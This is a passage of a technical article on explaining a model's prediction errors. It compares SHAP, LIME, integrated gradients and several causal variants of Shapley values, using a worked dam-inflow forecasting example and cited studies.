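# Finding the Causes of a Model's Prediction Errors: Causal Root-Cause Attribution and Feature Attribution Compared

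## Prediction errors, causal graphs and Shapley values

A prediction error, or residual, is the difference between the actual outcome and a model's prediction for one case, written r = Y − f(X), where Y is the outcome, X the inputs and f the model. A loss is a number that scores how bad the prediction was, such as the squared error r². Two groups of methods are used to explain large errors. Feature attribution divides a model's output, or its loss, among the model's inputs. Its best-known methods are SHAP, which treats the inputs as players in a game, LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes between a reference input and the actual one. Causal root-cause attribution places the error in a diagram of causes and effects and divides responsibility for it among the processes that generated the data. The two groups address different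 questions, but their results are easy to confuse because both often use the same formula, the Shapley value from game theory.

Dam operators need to know how much water will arrive in the next hour. In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) studied a model that forecasts this for the Taisetsu Dam in Hokkaido, Japan, from recent inflow and estimates of soil water at seven rainfall stations. Suppose that a much simpler model forecasts an inflow of 90 cubic metres per second one night, and the actual inflow is 120. The error is 30 and the squared error is 900, and an engineer wants to know why the forecast was too low.

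She could be asking why the model predicted 90. The answer depends only on f and the numbers it received, so it would be the same if the forecast had been perfect. Or she could be asking which inputs made the loss larger or smaller. That answer also depends on the observed inflow, but the inputs are still just numbers given to a program. Or she could be asking what outside the model caused the error, which might be a cloudburst, a broken gauge or a sluice that somebody opened upstream. The cause need not be among the model's inputs, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out for changes in performance in *Why did the Model Fail?*

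### A causal model of the river

Let X₁ be the rain over the upper catchment, X₂ the water in the soil and Y the inflow to the dam. Rain wets the soil, and both rain and soil water feed the river. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, so the arrows are X₁ → X₂, X₁ → Y and X₂ → Y, and they form no loop. The mechanism of a variable is the process that generates it from its direct causes. A mechanism can be written as a conditional distribution (how soil water varies at a given rainfall) or as an equation with a noise term, which stands for everything that affects the variable apart from its direct causes in the graph. A graph together with such an equation for every variable is a structural causal model. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) has a model with the same three arrows and unspecified functions. The numbers below are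 invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

X₁ := U₁

X₂ := 0.5 X₁ + U₂

Y := X₁ + 2 X₂ + U_Y

The U's are the noise terms. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, which can't be reversed like an ordinary equation. For example, draining the soil does not stop the rain. On an average night, U₁ is 20, U₂ is 10 and U_Y is 0, so rain is 20, soil water is 20 and inflow is 60.

The forecasting model sees only the soil water, and predicts f(X₂) = 3 X₂. This is not a badly trained model. If the noise terms are independent and U₁ has twice the standard deviation of U₂, then 3 X₂ is the best straight-line forecast of Y that anyone can make from X₂ alone. It still makes errors, of course, and the equations show where they come from. Substituting them into r = Y − 3 X₂ gives

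r = 0.5 U₁ − U₂ + U_Y.

The error is a function of only the noise terms. The same substitution works for any variable in such a model, and *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on it. Each variable's noise term represents what that variable contributes beyond what it inherits from its causes.

On the bad night, U₁ was 60 because of a cloudburst, and U₂ was 0 because ground hardened by a dry spell absorbed less water than usual. Soil water therefore stood at 30 and the inflow at 120. A root cause is a variable whose own mechanism behaved abnormally, so both rain and soil water qualify. The inflow does not, although it was twice its ordinary value, because U_Y was 0 and the whole excess came from upstream variables. This definition is close to current usage. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues,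 2026) describes root-cause analysis as identifying faulty mechanisms by comparing anomalous observations with regular ones. "Abnormal" can mean two things, however. When only an unlikely noise value would explain an observation, Budhathoki and colleagues conclude that either the noise behaved unexpectedly or the equation did not hold in that case, and one night's data cannot show which.

The independence of the noise terms is a substantive assumption, called causal sufficiency. It means that no unmeasured variable influences two or more of the measured ones. A warm front that brings rain and also melts snow in the hills would violate it, because it would affect both U₁ and U_Y.

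### Observing, setting, and asking what would have happened

The note *3 layer causal hierarchy* sorts questions by whether they involve seeing, doing or imagining. Its examples include whether aspirin will cure a headache and whether it was the aspirin that stopped one. The river model gives a different number for each activity.

Suppose the engineer observes that soil water is 30. High soil water is evidence of heavy rain, so her best estimate of the rain rises to 30, and she should expect an inflow of 30 + 2 × 30 = 90, which is the model's forecast. Now suppose that a crew pumps water into the ground until it holds 30. This is an intervention, written do(X₂ := 30). We compute its effect by replacing the equation for X₂ with the constant 30 and leaving the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrow from rain to soil, so soil water is no longer evidence about rain. The expected rain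 stays at its average of 20, and the expected inflow is 20 + 2 × 30 = 80.

A counterfactual is about the particular night, in this case what the inflow would have been if the soil had held only 20. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* gives the standard procedure in three steps. The first is to recover the noise terms from what happened, here 60, 0 and 0. The second is to replace the equation for soil water with X₂ := 20. The third is to run the model forward with the recovered noise, which gives 60 + 40 = 100. The same intervention on a night we know nothing about gives an expected inflow of only 60, because we no longer hold the cloudburst fixed.

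Counterfactuals require more knowledge of the system than interventions do. A causal graph with conditional distributions is enough to compute the effect of pumping, but recovering the noise of one night requires the structural equations. Nobody can rerun the night to check the result, and some critics regard counterfactual claims as unscientific for that reason. But counterfactuals seem hard to avoid here, because "What caused this error?" is a question about a case that has already happened.

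"Soil water" is also ambiguous, since it may mean the water in the ground or the number that the program receives. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate symbols for the two. The difference affects the error. If the ground had held 20 that night, the inflow would have been 100, the forecast 60 and the error 40. If somebody had instead typed 20 into the program, the inflow would have stayed at 120 and the error would have been 60. Feature attribution is causal in the narrow sense that the number typed in causes the program's output, and it involves no claim about rain and soil.

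### One large error and a fall in average performance

The discussion so far has concerned one night, but operators may also notice that the forecasts have been worse since the spring. Zhang and colleagues measure performance by the expected loss, the average loss over all the cases an environment produces, and ask what changed it between two environments.

The evidence for explaining one night's error is a few noise values, whereas explaining an average error requires two datasets, and the possible causes are mechanisms that have changed and stayed changed. A night with 60 units of rain could come from a rain mechanism that produces such a night every few years, so it would be odd to retrain the model because of it. If mean rainfall has risen from 20 to 40, however, the average error goes from 0 to 10 and the mean squared error rises by 100, even though no single night may look remarkable.

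Seeing that a model's inputs have shifted does not reveal which mechanism changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which users will let their subscriptions lapse. Suppose recorded activity falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or an identifier mismatch may have broken a database join, causing the pipeline to fill the activity counts with zeros, although users' intentions haven't changed. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but a change in the users may require retraining the model, while a failed join requires fixing the pipeline.

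Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the change in loss can't identify the cause either. A model predicts Y as cX, where c is a constant. In the first case, X causes Y through Y := X + noise, and the mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the second, Y causes X through X := Y + noise, and the mean of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. With noise of the same variance, the expected squared error changes by (1 − c)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases. But the change should be attributed to the mechanism of X in the first case and to the mechanism of Y in the second. The causal direction therefore has to come from something other than the size of the loss, and their method takes the causal graph as given.

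### Sharing out a total: the Shapley value

The cloudburst and the baked ground both contributed to the error on the bad night, and together they raised the squared error by more than the sum of their separate effects. With the cloudburst and ordinary ground, the error would have been 20 and the squared error 400. With ordinary rain and baked ground, the error would have been 10 and the squared error 100. The actual squared error was 900, and it is not obvious how to attribute the remaining 400.

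Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for problems of this form in 1953. There is a set N of n players, and a value function v that assigns to every subset S of players, or coalition, what that coalition achieves. In the present game the players are the noise terms of rain and soil, and v(S) is the squared error when the players in S keep their values from the bad night and the rest have their average values. So v(∅) = 0, v({rain}) = 400, v({soil}) = 100 and v({rain, soil}) = 900. The Shapley value of player i is

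φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the players line up in random order. A player's Shapley value is thus its average contribution over all orders of joining.

Two players can join in two orders, each with weight ½. Rain adds 400 if it joins first and 900 − 100 = 800 if it joins after soil, so its share is 600. Soil adds 100 if it joins first and 900 − 400 = 500 if it joins after rain, so its share is 300. The shares sum to 900.

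Four axioms single out this rule. Efficiency requires that the shares add up to the total, v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry requires equal shares for players who add the same amount to every coalition. The dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Linearity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. (The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three, with an efficiency axiom worded so that it covers dummies as well.)

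Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch why no other rule satisfies all four, and the river game can illustrate their argument. The game is the sum of three simpler ones, the first worth 400 whenever rain is present, the second worth 100 whenever soil is present, and the third worth 400 only when both are. In the first, soil is a dummy, so rain must get the whole 400, and for the same reason soil must get the whole 100 in the second. In the third, the players are interchangeable, so each must get 200. By linearity, these shares add up to 600 for rain and 300 for soil. Any finite game can be split this way, but the number of coalitions doubles with each new player, so for large games people average over a random sample of orders instead.

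The axioms determine how to divide a total once the players and the value function have been chosen, but not whether those choices were right. Consider the engineer's three questions again, with the average night as the point of comparison. If the total is the forecast and the only player is the model's one input, the soil-water reading gets +30, since it moved the forecast from 60 to 90. If the total is the loss, with the river held at 120, the reading gets −2,700, because the average value of 20 would have produced a squared error of 3,600 instead of 900. In the causal game, whose players are the noise terms, the soil gets +300. These figures do not contradict one another, because the reading made the forecast better than it would otherwise have been, even though the state of the ground contributed to the error. Rain accounts for two thirds of the total in the causal game but does not appear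 in the other two, because it is not an input to the model.

Shapley values depend on the reference point as much as on the choice of players. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). If absent inputs take the value 0, each input gets ½. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, although the model and prediction are the same. Other methods draw the missing values from data, which requires choosing whether the draw should depend on the inputs that are present.

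Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that this variety ends up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless." This is right as a warning against citing the axioms to defend a particular explanation, but it seems too strong as a criticism of the formula, which does remove the need to choose an arbitrary order of players in any given game.

The players can also be training examples or mechanisms. In one game mentioned in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), they are training examples, and v(S) is the loss of a model trained only on the examples in S. To explain a fall in average performance, Zhang and colleagues use the mechanisms as players, and v(S) is the change in expected loss when only the mechanisms in S have moved to their new state. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*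 (2025) applies this idea to models that outline structures in medical images, where one might ask what would happen if the annotation protocol changed but the scanners did not. To explain a single error, Budhathoki and colleagues keep the noise terms as players but divide an outlier score instead of the squared error used in the river game. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability of an event at least as extreme.

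The more a question concerns the world outside the program, the more the person asking it has to know beforehand.

| Question | Method family | Players | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model predict this value? | Feature attribution of a prediction (SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients) | The model's inputs | Access to the model; a reference input, data or a rule for perturbing inputs |
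| Which inputs made the loss larger or smaller? | Feature attribution of a loss | The model's inputs | The same, and the observed outcome |
| What in the world caused this error? | Causal root-cause attribution of one error | The noise terms of the variables | A causal graph, and equations from which one can recover the noise |
| What lowered average performance? | Causal attribution of a performance change | The mechanisms, as conditional distributions | A causal graph, and data with outcomes from before and after the change |

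## What SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients say about an error

The engineer at the dam has a forecast of 90 and an inflow of 120, and she may well have a software package for feature attribution. Running it on the error would give her the same scores as running it on the forecast, apart from a change of sign, even though the error looks closer to what she wants to know. She would also have got the same scores if the inflow had been 60.

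### How the three methods divide a prediction

The river model f(x₂) = 3x₂ illustrates how each method works. Soil water was 30 that night, compared with an average of 20.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the ordinary case. It follows the straight line from x′ to the actual input x and averages the model's slope along the way. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

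or the distance the input has moved times its average slope. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). With 20 as the baseline, soil water gets 10 × 3 = 30.

SHAP applies the Shapley formula with the inputs as players. Here v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the rest are replaced with substitutes. The shares add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, so soil water gets 30 again. Researchers disagree about where the substitutes should come from, and the end of this section covers that dispute.

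LIME draws perhaps a thousand points close to x, computes the model's output at each, and fits a linear formula to the results, usually with a penalty that pushes small slopes to zero. It returns the slopes as the explanation. Without the penalty, the slope in the river model is 3, which is a sensitivity, not a share of any total.

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are more closely related than they appear. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) shows that integrated gradients, averaged over many baselines drawn from the data, agrees with SHAP up to the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion. LIME without its penalty is the derivative of integrated gradients as the baseline approaches x.

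### Why the outcome drops out

Idé and Abe apply SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients to the deviation F(x, y) = f(x) − y, which is the residual with its sign reversed. They prove that the inputs' scores are "deviation-agnostic", meaning that they don't depend on y.

The proof for integrated gradients takes one line. The outcome is a constant as far as the inputs are concerned, so F has the same slopes as f. For the Shapley value, every coalition's value changes from v(S) to v(S) − y, and what input i adds on joining becomes

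[v(S ∪ {i}) − y] − [v(S) − y] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

The outcome y enters linearly, so it cancels in every difference that SHAP averages. In LIME, subtracting the same y from the model's output at all thousand points changes the best-fitting formula's intercept but not its slopes. The penalty doesn't alter this, because it applies only to the slopes.

Idé and Abe also ran the comparison on a wave-shaped surface with two inputs. They took two cases with identical inputs, for which the model predicts 0, and gave the first an outcome of +1 and the second −1. Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME each produced the same scores for both cases, although the prediction was too low for the first and too high for the second.

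SHAP values can sum to zero even when the error is large. Suppose that soil water had been exactly 20 and that somebody had opened a sluice upstream, so that the inflow was 150 against a forecast of 60. SHAP divides up the difference between this forecast and the average forecast, which is zero, so it attributes none of the error of 90. Something similar happened when Idé and Abe explained an outlier in a model of Boston house prices. Integrated gradients gave a large weight to the number of rooms, but the weight vanished under SHAP because the district had a fairly ordinary number of rooms. When they recomputed the SHAP score on ten resamples of 100 cases each, its standard deviation was larger than the score.

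These scores may still help identify the right inputs. Idé and Abe took the five largest outliers in each of three datasets and compared the top quarter of inputs under each method with the top quarter under their own method, which does depend on y. The average overlap was between 0.80 and 1.00 for LIME, between 0.67 and 0.80 for SHAP, and at most 0.30 for a simple measure of how unusual each input was. Some agreement is expected because an input that hardly affects the prediction will score low on any of these methods. Idé and Abe also used another attribution method as the benchmark, rather than known causes.

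The theorems cover the deviation f(x) − y, and it would be a mistake to conclude from them that SHAP can't be applied to errors at all. Squaring the deviation is enough to bring the outcome back. Expanding (f − y)² gives f² − 2yf + y². The last term cancels as before, but the middle one does not, and by linearity

φᵢ[(f − y)²] = φᵢ[f²] − 2y φᵢ[f].

For the soil-water reading this is 4,500 − 60y, which gives −2,700 at an inflow of 120, as in the previous section, and +900 at an inflow of 60. For the absolute error, if every prediction in the calculation lies below the outcome, then |f − y| equals y − f, and the scores depend on the outcome only through the direction of the error.

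### SHAP applied to the loss

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used Shapley values of the loss to monitor a model after deployment. Their algorithm for models built from decision trees computes these values by comparing each case with a set of background cases (200 in their experiments), which supply the values of missing inputs. To do this, it treats the inputs as independent of one another.

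Lundberg and colleagues tested a model that predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals over four years, with 2,185 inputs for each procedure. They trained the model on the first year and used the other three to simulate deployment. Two thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a typical coding error.

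The swap did not noticeably change the overall loss, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. But the loss attribution for the "room 6" input moved clearly from negative to positive at the moment of the swap. Lundberg and colleagues add that monitoring the inputs' statistics would also have missed the swap if the hospital used the two rooms equally often, since each label would have been as frequent as before.

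The same plots revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The score for general anaesthesia spiked early in the deployment period because a link between two electronic records had broken at one hospital, leaving the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures. The feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a heart procedure, lowered the loss at first, but it gradually helped less and by the end raised the loss. New catheters and staffing changes had shortened the procedure, and the model was still predicting the older, longer durations.

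A negative score means that, given how the model uses the input, the input's value made the loss smaller than substitute values from the background data would have, and a positive score means it made the loss larger. This is useful, but the score doesn't show whether the input was recorded wrongly or the hospital had changed, so Lundberg and colleagues go a little far when they write that the method assigns blame "directly to the problematic features." The score rose from below zero to above it both in the room swap, where the recorded input was wrong and the hospital was running as usual, and in the ablation case, where the recorded input was correct and the hospital had changed. The researchers had to go back to the hospital to find out which kind of problem they had.

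A faulty input can also go unnoticed when it improves predictions. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) took a model that predicts deaths from health-survey data and converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in the last four years of the data. The loss attributions for weight exposed the change among people who died, but did not clearly expose it among people who survived. The model associated higher weight with a lower risk of death, so the inflated values made its predictions for survivors more accurate.

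The method also cannot attribute an error that does not pass through the inputs. On the night the sluice was opened, soil water was at its average, so the squared error is the same whether the program uses the actual reading or the average one. The reading therefore gets an attribution of 0, and the whole loss of 8,100 remains in v(∅), which is not attributed to any input.

All of this requires knowing the outcome, which may arrive late or never. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) addresses the period before it arrives by comparing the SHAP values of new predictions with those of predictions on the training data. A difference shows that the features contribute differently to the new predictions, but not whether those predictions are less accurate. In the ablation case, if procedures get shorter while the patients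 and records stay the same, the inputs, predictions and SHAP values also stay the same, even if the errors grow.

### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, start from the outcome instead. They ask what change δ to the inputs would have made the observed outcome look normal to the model. In the usual version, δ is the vector that minimises

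[y − f(x + δ)]² / 2σ² + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|.

The first term measures how badly the model fits the outcome after the change, relative to σ², the typical squared error for similar cases. The other two terms keep the change small and confine it to a few inputs. The user can add a penalty to exclude impossible input values. The method needs neither the model's internals nor its training data. Idé and colleagues describe the result as the deviation "measured horizontally". They keep the outcome fixed and change the inputs until the model's prediction matches it.

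The table compares the methods' results for the river model when the soil-water reading is 30, the forecast is 90 and only the inflow varies. For an inflow of 120, with penalties small enough to neglect, the reading would have to be 40 for the forecast to match, so δ is +10. SHAP and integrated gradients use the average reading of 20 as their reference.

| Actual inflow | Residual | SHAP or integrated gradients of f(x) − y | LIME slope of f(x) − y | SHAP of the squared error | Likelihood compensation |
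|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −30 | +30 | 3 | +900 | −10 |
| 90 | 0 | +30 | 3 | −900 | 0 |
| 120 | +30 | +30 | 3 | −2,700 | +10 |

The scores are easy to put into words. For one Boston district, the compensation for the number of rooms was negative, which Idé and Abe interpret as slightly too many rooms for such a low price. In the Californian data, one outlying district had an unusually low median income and unusually large households. The largest compensation was an increase in income, and the compensation for household size was close to zero because household size has little to do with house prices there.

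Such a score is not a causal statement, although Idé and colleagues say that it suggests an action that might bring the case back to normal. In the river example, that action would leave an error of 20, because if the ground had really held 40 that night, the inflow would have been 60 + 2 × 40 = 140 and the forecast 120. Likelihood compensation changes the soil reading but keeps the inflow at 120. That describes a faulty soil sensor, because wetter ground would also have raised the river.

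The score also depends only on the model, the inputs, the outcome, σ² and the penalties. A reading of 30 and an inflow of 120 give +10 whether the extra water came from a cloudburst or an open sluice, or never existed because the flow meter was broken. Idé and Abe concede part of this, writing that the attribution problem is ill-posed for any method if the recorded outcome is wrong by far more than the usual noise. That seems right for any method that must assign responsibility to an input.

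### What stands in for a missing input

SHAP has to compute the model's output with some inputs absent, but models usually can't run with inputs missing, so values must be supplied in one of two main ways. The marginal version draws the absent inputs from their overall distribution, regardless of the inputs that are present. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the inputs that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

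Suppose we add the rain gauge to the river model's inputs, but training gives it a weight of zero, so the forecast is still 3x₂. On the bad night rain was 60 and soil water 30. The marginal version attributes 0 to rain and the full +30 to soil water. The conditional version attributes the full +30 to rain, which has no effect on the model's output, and 0 to soil water, the only input that does. This is because rain of 60 implies an expected soil water of 40, and so an expected forecast of 120. Rain adds 60 if it is included first and 0 if it is included after soil water, so its average share is 30. Soil water adds 30 if it is included first and 90 − 120 = −30 if it is included after rain, so its average share is 0.

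Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, proposed the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition. Attribution should measure what each input does to the output, which means setting some inputs and leaving the others alone. Typing 60 into the rain field does not change the number in the soil field. The absent inputs should therefore keep their natural joint distribution, with no adjustment for the values that were set, which gives the marginal expectation. Strictly speaking, the conditional version does not break the dummy axiom, because the axiom is about the value function v. Under conditional expectations, v changes when rain is added to the inputs that are set, even though changing rain never changes f.

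The usual objection to marginal Shapley values is that they evaluate the model on inputs that could never occur. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a person under 16 who holds a driving licence. No training data constrains the model's output for such a person, but that output is still included in the average. Rozenfeld still prefers the marginal version and treats the problem as a practical one of sparse data and poor extrapolation. I doubt it can be dismissed so easily when explaining errors, because a large error is often a sign that the case was unusual.

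Those who prefer conditional values also have an answer to the complaint about unused inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses the conditional version, cites the view that such values reflect the model's dependence on "the information communicated by each feature". On this view the rain reading deserves its credit, whichever field the program multiplies by 3, because anyone who knew only the rain could have guessed that the forecast would be high. Some researchers have therefore proposed using marginal values to audit a program and conditional values to study relationships in the data.

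Software has largely moved to marginal Shapley values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version of SHAP for tree models, use them by default. The paper itself studies conditional Shapley values, which require estimating a distribution for every possible coalition of features. According to the paper, existing packages for conditional importance give no confidence intervals with established guarantees, and it develops statistical methods to provide them.

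Ease of reading is a poor guide to the choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) includes a third variant, which draws each absent input separately from its own distribution and so ignores even the correlations among the absent inputs. This variant produces more impossible cases than the ordinary marginal version, yet the analysts in the study rated it the clearest. Chen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, drawing the substitutes from a comparable group. When they compared a 74-year-old man with other older men instead of the general population, the effect of sex disappeared and physical activity became much more important. Restricting the group may reduce impossible cases, but the attributions then explain how his prediction differs from those for other older men, rather than from those for the general population.

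Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that studies should report the ones they make. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Reporting the assumptions would let a reader see why two explanations differ, but not which one answers the reader's question.

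In the river example, the conditional version used only a correlation to give the rain reading all the credit. Because the cloudburst really was a cause of the error, an investigator may wrongly conclude that the method found the cause. The scores would be identical if wet soil somehow produced rain, provided that the joint distribution of the two stayed the same. For two inputs, Rozenfeld shows that the conditional shares are the average of the shares one would get by assuming that the first input causes the second and those one would get by assuming the reverse. If rain causes soil water, rain gets 60 and soil water gets −30. If soil water causes rain, rain gets 0 and soil water gets 30. The average is 30 for rain and 0 for soil water, and half of it comes from the false assumption that soil water causes rain. Someone who knows the causal direction can drop that half, which is the starting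 point for Shapley values that use a causal graph.

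## Shapley values computed with a causal graph

An engineer who knows that rain wets the soil can discard the order in which soil water joins before rain. The remaining order gives rain +60 and soil water −30.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, turned this idea into a general method. The Shapley formula weights every order of joining equally, but they allow any weights that add up to one. To favour root causes, they keep only the orders in which each known cause comes before its effects. Reversing the rule favours immediate causes. The shares still add up to the total and satisfy the dummy and linearity axioms, but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues see dropping symmetry as an advantage. If one feature causes and fully determines another, the two carry the same information, and symmetry would split credit that arguably belongs to the cause.

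The method can use very incomplete causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and required only that age, sex, native country and race be added before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. That is a lot, because the model is right 85% of the time and always guessing the more common class would be right 76% of the time. Adding sex early raises its value because sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which would otherwise get the credit.

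### Setting features instead of observing them

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ],

the expected prediction when an intervention sets the features in S to their actual values and the other features respond as the causal graph dictates.

In the river model, the shares are the same as in conditional SHAP, 30 for rain and 0 for soil water. Rain has no causes in this graph, so setting it and observing it have the same consequences, and soil water determines the forecast either way. If wet soil caused rain, setting rain to 60 would leave the soil at 20, and the causal shares would change to 0 for rain and 30 for soil water. The conditional shares would stay the same.

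The new value function also separates direct from indirect effects. When feature i joins a coalition S, its direct effect is

E[ f(X with Xᵢ replaced by xᵢ) | do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ],

the change in the prediction if the remaining features don't respond to the new value. The indirect effect is the further change when they do. Rain's direct effect is zero, since the forecast gives it no weight, so its whole share of 30 is indirect. Marginal SHAP contains only direct effects.

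Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees on both days. Marginal SHAP explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mainly by temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric Shapley values put most of the weight on the season, and causal Shapley values divided it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, but they had no correct answer to compare it with, and they leave it to user studies to test whether practitioners agree.

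Their objection to asymmetric values is easier to check. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a value of ¼. If we add a causal link of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 for the first and ½ for the second, although the data and the model are unchanged. The causal Shapley values remain at ¼.

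Few users can draw a complete graph. Heskes and colleagues require only that users sort the features into groups in causal order and state why the features within each group are correlated. Setting one feature changes the others in its group if the features influence one another, but not if a hidden common cause explains the correlation. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values from this information.

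*Shapley Flow* (2020) assigns credit to the graph's arrows rather than to its features. Suppose we draw the soil's noise term as a separate source. The arrow from rain to soil water carries +60, the arrow from the noise carries −30, and the arrow from soil water to the forecast carries their sum, +30. The credit entering a node equals the credit leaving it. If every feature connects only to the model, the method gives the same results as SHAP.

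### Explaining the river instead of the forecast

Asymmetric values, causal Shapley values and Shapley flow, as used so far, explain the program's output. To explain the inflow itself, Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in 2022, which replace the prediction with the outcome:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

On the bad night, v is 60 for the empty coalition, 140 for rain alone, 80 for soil water alone, and 120 for both. Rain's share is 60 and soil water's is 0.

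These shares add up to the difference between the expected inflow at the features' actual values and the average inflow, so they omit whatever else happened that night. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, fill the gap by adding the outcome's noise term as a player. If the noise simply adds to the outcome, and no hidden variable influences both the outcome and a feature, its share is exactly

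y − E[ Y | the direct causes of Y ].

On the night the sluice was open, with average rain and soil water, that share is 90, and SHAP attributed none of it to any feature. The expression is also the residual of an ideal model that uses every direct cause and has learned the mechanism perfectly. Such a model's errors do not depend on upstream variables. The dam's model leaves out rain, so upstream noise can enter its error.

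Nobody has performed the interventions that define v(S), so the analyst has to deduce each value from observational data and the graph. Hidden common causes can make this impossible, and a single coalition whose value can't be deduced might invalidate the calculation after hours of work. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that it is enough to check interventions on one variable at a time. If the data and graph determine the effect of every single-variable intervention, they also determine the value of every coalition. If any check fails, the do-Shapley values are not identifiable without further assumptions. For 20 features, this means 20 checks instead of up to 1,048,576.

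The calculation has also become practical. Jung and colleagues needed a separate formula, and separately trained models, for each coalition. Parafita and colleagues train one structural causal model on the data and use it to simulate all the interventions. The learned equations may differ from the true ones, but if the graph is right and the model reproduces the data's distribution, its estimates of all identifiable causal quantities are correct. They also skip redundant coalitions. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). For larger random graphs with a tenth of the possible arrows, skipping these coalitions removed about 90% of the evaluations. In a test with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, it reduced the time only from 26 minutes to 21.

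Witter and colleagues list all the coalitions that differ in their effect and compute the shares exactly. For n features, the number of such coalitions ranges from n to 2ⁿ, and in 156 real datasets it was often well below the maximum. Because nobody knows the true graphs behind these datasets, the researchers learned graphs from the data and treated them as correct. Their experiments therefore show that the method computes the shares accurately and quickly, but they do not establish that the attributions are true.

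A do-Shapley value still averages over all the nights on which the features might have been set to these values. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) define a counterfactual version for a single event. It keeps the noise of the actual case and computes what would have happened if some features had taken the values of another case drawn at random. In the linear river model the shares are again 60 and 0, but the two versions can give different shares when variables interact with noise.

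Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, point out that causal Shapley values can also give weight to a feature that played no part in the actual decision. In one example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If half of all applicants are men and half have good credit, independently, the average chance of a loan is ¼, and either being a woman or having bad credit is enough to reduce it to 0. The causal Shapley value of each is therefore −⅛, although nobody looked at Alice's credit. Their method holds fixed some of what actually happened, such as the fact that Alice never failed a credit check. With that fact held fixed, she would have received the loan if she had been a man, so the method ranks her gender above her credit. It requires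 a full probabilistic causal model, and the analyst has to choose how to weight the facts held fixed.

### Features that matter only through conditioning

do-Shapley values are zero for any feature that does not cause the outcome. That makes them useless when the features are symptoms, as in medical tests. Conditional values do credit symptoms, but they also credit features that have no connection with the outcome at all.

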